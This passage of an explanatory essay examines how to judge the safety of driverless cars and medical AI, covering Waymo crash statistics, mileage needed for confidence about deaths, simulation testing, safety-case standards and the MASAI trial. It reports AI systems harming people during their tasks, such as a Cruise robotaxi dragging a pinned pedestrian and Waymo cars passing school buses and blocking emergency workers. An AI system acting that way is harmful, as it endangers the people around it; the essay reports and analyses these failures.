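Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, while driverless car companies have to report almost everything. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its cars' reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so if people fail to report some of those too, its cars do even better than the table shows.

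Empty cars are a more serious complication because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect using crash reports from every company that files them. Of 167 driverless crashes, 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

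Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent. This drop is good evidence that empty cars do not account for most of the improvement.

The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than the newest ones. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. No comparable study has excluded drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody records how many miles they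 drive.

Jang's data may also bear on common sense. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was standing still in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Some of these cars will have stopped because that was the safest thing to do, but others may have stopped where no other driver would expect it, even though a stationary car looks blameless in crash statistics. Waymo counts such crashes regardless of fault, so they do not distort its totals, but the totals do not show how often its cars stop in senseless places.

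The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it does not cover Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted the same gap in the IIHS study and reported that freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Despite these limits, Waymo's cars still have far fewer injury crashes on those streets than the average human driver. This result does not extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

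### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Suppose human drivers have $r$ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers covers $m$ miles without one is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rm}$$

To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is safer, one needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent. That requires $e^{-rm} \le 0.05$, so

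$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

This calculation gives about 275 million miles at the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made it well known in 2016. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman uses a round rate of one death per 100 million miles and gets 300 million.

Waymo's mileage has almost reached that level, but the calculation assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage still too low for one.

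A fleet can also fail the test despite being safer than human drivers. If its true death rate is half the human rate, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles is 1.5, and the chance of none is only 22 per cent, so it would fail nearly four times out of five.

The number of miles a fleet needs also depends on the human rate it is compared with. The national figure of 1.09 covers country roads and motorways, and it counts each death once, although a fatal crash often involves two vehicles. A fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo shows the effect of this difference using all police-reported American crashes in 2022, when there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A human rate calculated on the same basis as the fleet's would be higher than 1.09, so the fleet would need fewer miles.

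### A good average and a repeated mistake

Suppose a driverless car meets an odd situation once every 100,000 miles and handles it wrongly half the time, and that one mistake in 500 injures somebody. These mistakes would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, which is too few to detect amid the random variation in Waymo's overall rate of 0.67. But a fleet that drives four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace last spring, would make the mistake 20 times a week.

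This is why hundreds of strange incidents do not contradict the crash statistics. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected such incidents from police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. Officials in Austin said Waymo cars had obstructed emergency workers responding to a mass shooting. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true, but the cars could still have a serious fault in one kind of situation.

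Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles, not by a "single viral video". He is right about comparing overall risk. But an incident involving one self-driving car is stronger evidence about the rest of its fleet than one person's crash is about other drivers, because every car in the fleet runs the same software.

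For example, in October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the woman pinned beneath it, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). A person who had just felt a body go under the car would know not to drive on. No crash rate would have revealed this gap in the software, because cars almost never encounter the situation.

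Software updates add to the problem. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions, arguing that separating them would leave too little data on each. This is statistically sound, but the published rates then cover a mix of past versions rather than the one on the road. At four million miles a week, driving 275 million miles on a single version would take about 16 months. The release that made the cars drive past school buses was in wide use for only about nine weeks. The fleet then drove about two million miles a week, or about 18 million in total. Human drivers would have had about four serious crashes over that distance, which is too few to detect even a large increase.

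Old evidence keeps some of its value after each update, because most of the system stays the same and the company retests the system. How far that evidence still applies depends on how good the retesting is.

### Staged and simulated tests

On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can repeat a rare situation as often as they like, but they first have to decide which situations to test. Some come from crash records. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver.

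Other situations come from a statistical model of traffic. Drawing them at random would waste nearly all the tests on uneventful driving, so engineers sample dangerous situations more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{crash}_i \cdot \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\text{crash}_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often that situation occurs in real traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the tests. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and the engineers make it happen in 500 of 1,000 tests. Each crash in those 500 tests then counts as 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002. If the car crashes in 50 of them and in no other tests, the estimate is one crash per 100,000 encounters. A random sample of 1,000 real encounters would probably not have included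 a single sharp cut-in.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports outside tests of Autoware.Universe, a driving system that anyone can download for free. The tests took place in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average driver. The tests also found situations that nobody had known were dangerous for this software. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate Waymo's. But regulators could require any company to undergo the same kind of test, including companies that publish no mileage.

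These methods don't show how a car will handle situations that the tests leave out. A traffic model that contains no police traffic breaks will never generate one, even if engineers run millions of tests. Once a list of test situations is known, developers will train on it, so a pass shows only that the car can handle the situations on it.

Engineers can estimate how much a list of known odd events leaves out. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a company has recorded 1,000 odd events on the road, and 120 of them are the only one of their kind, the next odd event has about a 12 per cent chance of being of a kind the company has never seen. Passing tests on all the known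 kinds does not reduce that figure. The estimate assumes that the cars will keep driving in similar places, so it fails when a company moves to a new city or onto freeways.

A driving test for humans lasts well under an hour and covers almost none of the situations the driver will later meet. It works because examiners can assume that the candidate already knows what fire, children and policemen are. A driverless car may perform the same manoeuvres equally well without that knowledge, so an examiner can conclude much less from its passing the same test.

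### Safety cases and the careful driver

Since no single test is enough, companies increasingly combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For example, the claim that the cars will not drive into deep water might depend on the claims that the sensors detect water, that the planner stops for it, and that staff withdraw the fleet before a storm. A reviewer can then look for the weak point, such as by asking what happens if the roads flood before any official warning, as they did in Atlanta.

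UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, sets out what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It sets no pass mark or minimum mileage, but it calls for the company to keep checking its assumptions after launch, using measurements that would show if one were false. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with a situation. Waymo's school bus fault was one example. The standard divides situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

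A safety case can fail if the people who write it start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. The official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Driverless car companies write their own safety cases and seldom publish them in full, so the public has to trust the company or its chosen auditor.

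Waymo aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves open what is reasonable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more specific. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people driving drunk or looking at their phones.

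Waymo's crash rates are probably low enough to meet the standard of a careful and competent driver on ordinary streets. Suppose careful drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles but account for half of the injury crashes. Their crash rate would then be 56 per cent of the average, while Waymo's is 18 per cent. It is less clear how the standard applies to a particular act. A careful and competent driver does not pass a school bus while children are getting off, and a court would not accept 20 years of safe driving as an excuse for doing so. If regulators apply the standard to each kind of situation, a fleet could meet it on average and still breach it at school buses.

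### Trials on patients

A diagnostic system can be right about more patients without making them healthier, because doctors also have to act on its advice and the treatment has to work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors alone find 80 of them, and with the system they could find 90. If doctors act on the advice for six of the extra ten, and treatment helps a third of those six, two patients benefit. But if the system raises false alarms for 5 per cent of the 900 healthy patients, 45 people have unnecessary tests, and one of them may suffer a complication. A score on past cases measures only how accurate the system's diagnoses are. To measure its effect on patients' health, researchers have to assign patients at random to care with or without the system.

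The Swedish MASAI trial tested a classifier in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, the classifier rated each mammogram's risk, and only those with the highest ratings went to two radiologists. The trial's main measure, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, was how many women had a cancer diagnosed after a clear result and before their next screening. There were 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women with the classifier and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new method was not appreciably worse. The new method also cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have harmed the women, and only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women will die.

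The trial supports using that classifier alongside radiologists in a screening programme, but it is much less informative about a language model that takes a history and suggests treatment. The randomised trial in Kenya is closer to that use, but its outcome was inconclusive. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true rate of failed treatment could be anywhere from 0.4 percentage points lower with the tool to 0.8 points higher. A trial would need about 35,000 patients to reliably detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent. The company would probably have replaced the model by the time researchers had recruited and followed that many.

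Regulators have begun to deal with software that changes after it goes on sale, though they seldom require trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices because they resemble a device already on sale, usually without a randomised trial. A company can now submit a plan listing the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. In 2025 draft guidance, the FDA also proposed that companies report results for different groups of patients and describe how they will monitor performance after sale.

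American law exempts certain programs that advise doctors from these rules. It does not treat them as medical devices, provided that the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. The exemption relies on doctors reviewing those reasons, but in the Kenyan clinics they often accepted harmful advice.

### Who decides what makes sense?

A test of common sense needs an answer key, and people may not agree on one. Stankovic cites figures of about 80 per cent agreement on technology facts and near 50 per cent on social norms. They come from *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, a study by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

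Whiting and Watts set out to measure what makes a claim commonsensical and how widely people share such claims, according to their abstract, which Lewis (2024) reprinted in *Who Knows*. Their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, CSSLab, reports that 2,046 people took part. Stankovic describes the study as a test of whether people agree that an AI system's output makes sense, which is not quite accurate because the participants judged statements, not the behaviour of machines.

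Whiting and Watts asked participants both whether they accepted a claim and whether they thought most other people would. A claim scores highly only if people agree about it and know that they agree. If 90 per cent of people accept a claim but many of them expect others to reject it, its score is lower than 90. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that people are evenly split. The highest scores went to plainly worded, factual statements about the physical world. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that on technical topics, people's expectations of one another were almost perfectly accurate on average.

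These results weaken tests of driving and diagnosis less than Stankovic suggests. Many of the failures in those fields concern physical facts that people agree on, such as that deep water stops a car or that a doctor cannot prescribe a tablet nobody makes. Test designers could ask a large group to judge each situation and keep only those on which nearly everyone agrees. The remaining cases would be easier to defend, but they would leave out many of the social judgments in driving, such as when to let another driver in.

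People can also agree on a rule and still break it. Penn Engineering gives the example of common sense that drivers should not use the pavement to get round a traffic jam, but adds that people often break such rules. A system that learned only from what drivers do could learn the violations as well as the rule.

### Is harm the better thing to measure?

Stankovic would put avoiding errors ahead of achieving common sense, which suggests measuring harm directly. People agree more readily on whether a car injured someone than on whether it behaved sensibly. Measuring harm also allows a fair comparison with human drivers and doctors, who make different mistakes from these systems. A car that sometimes stops for no reason but rarely hits anyone is better than one that drives smoothly but kills people.

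Counting harm still takes judgement. To compare Waymo with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues had to decide which minor collisions a reasonable person would report to the police, which IIHS calls a "common-sense standard". They put the share that met this standard at 22 per cent. When Jang had a language model apply a written version of it, the share was 27 per cent. The model's classification also changed in about 18 per cent of cases when Jang added or removed details that should have made no difference. The judgement is harder in medicine, because a patient may get worse for many reasons and someone has to estimate what would have happened with different advice.

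The greater weakness of harm as a measure is that it comes late and depends on luck. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so regulators who counted only injuries would record nothing until one hit a child. Similarly, if a doctor catches a system's dangerous prescription, the patient is unharmed but the system is no safer.

Systems should be judged acceptable or not by the overall harm they cause, and counts of specific dangerous acts should give early warning. Inspectors can define these acts without agreeing on what common sense is. They can count how often a car enters a closed lane, or a model stops one medicine before arranging its replacement, and divide by the number of times it could have done so. Someone still has to choose which acts to count, and common sense helps here because almost any adult can suggest some. The counts also have to track real danger,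 since counting hard braking, for example, could penalise a car for stopping in time.

Companies already hold most of the data needed to test self-driving cars for safety, but the public mostly sees data on crashes. Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators as well, but Maxwell reports that it failed to advance.
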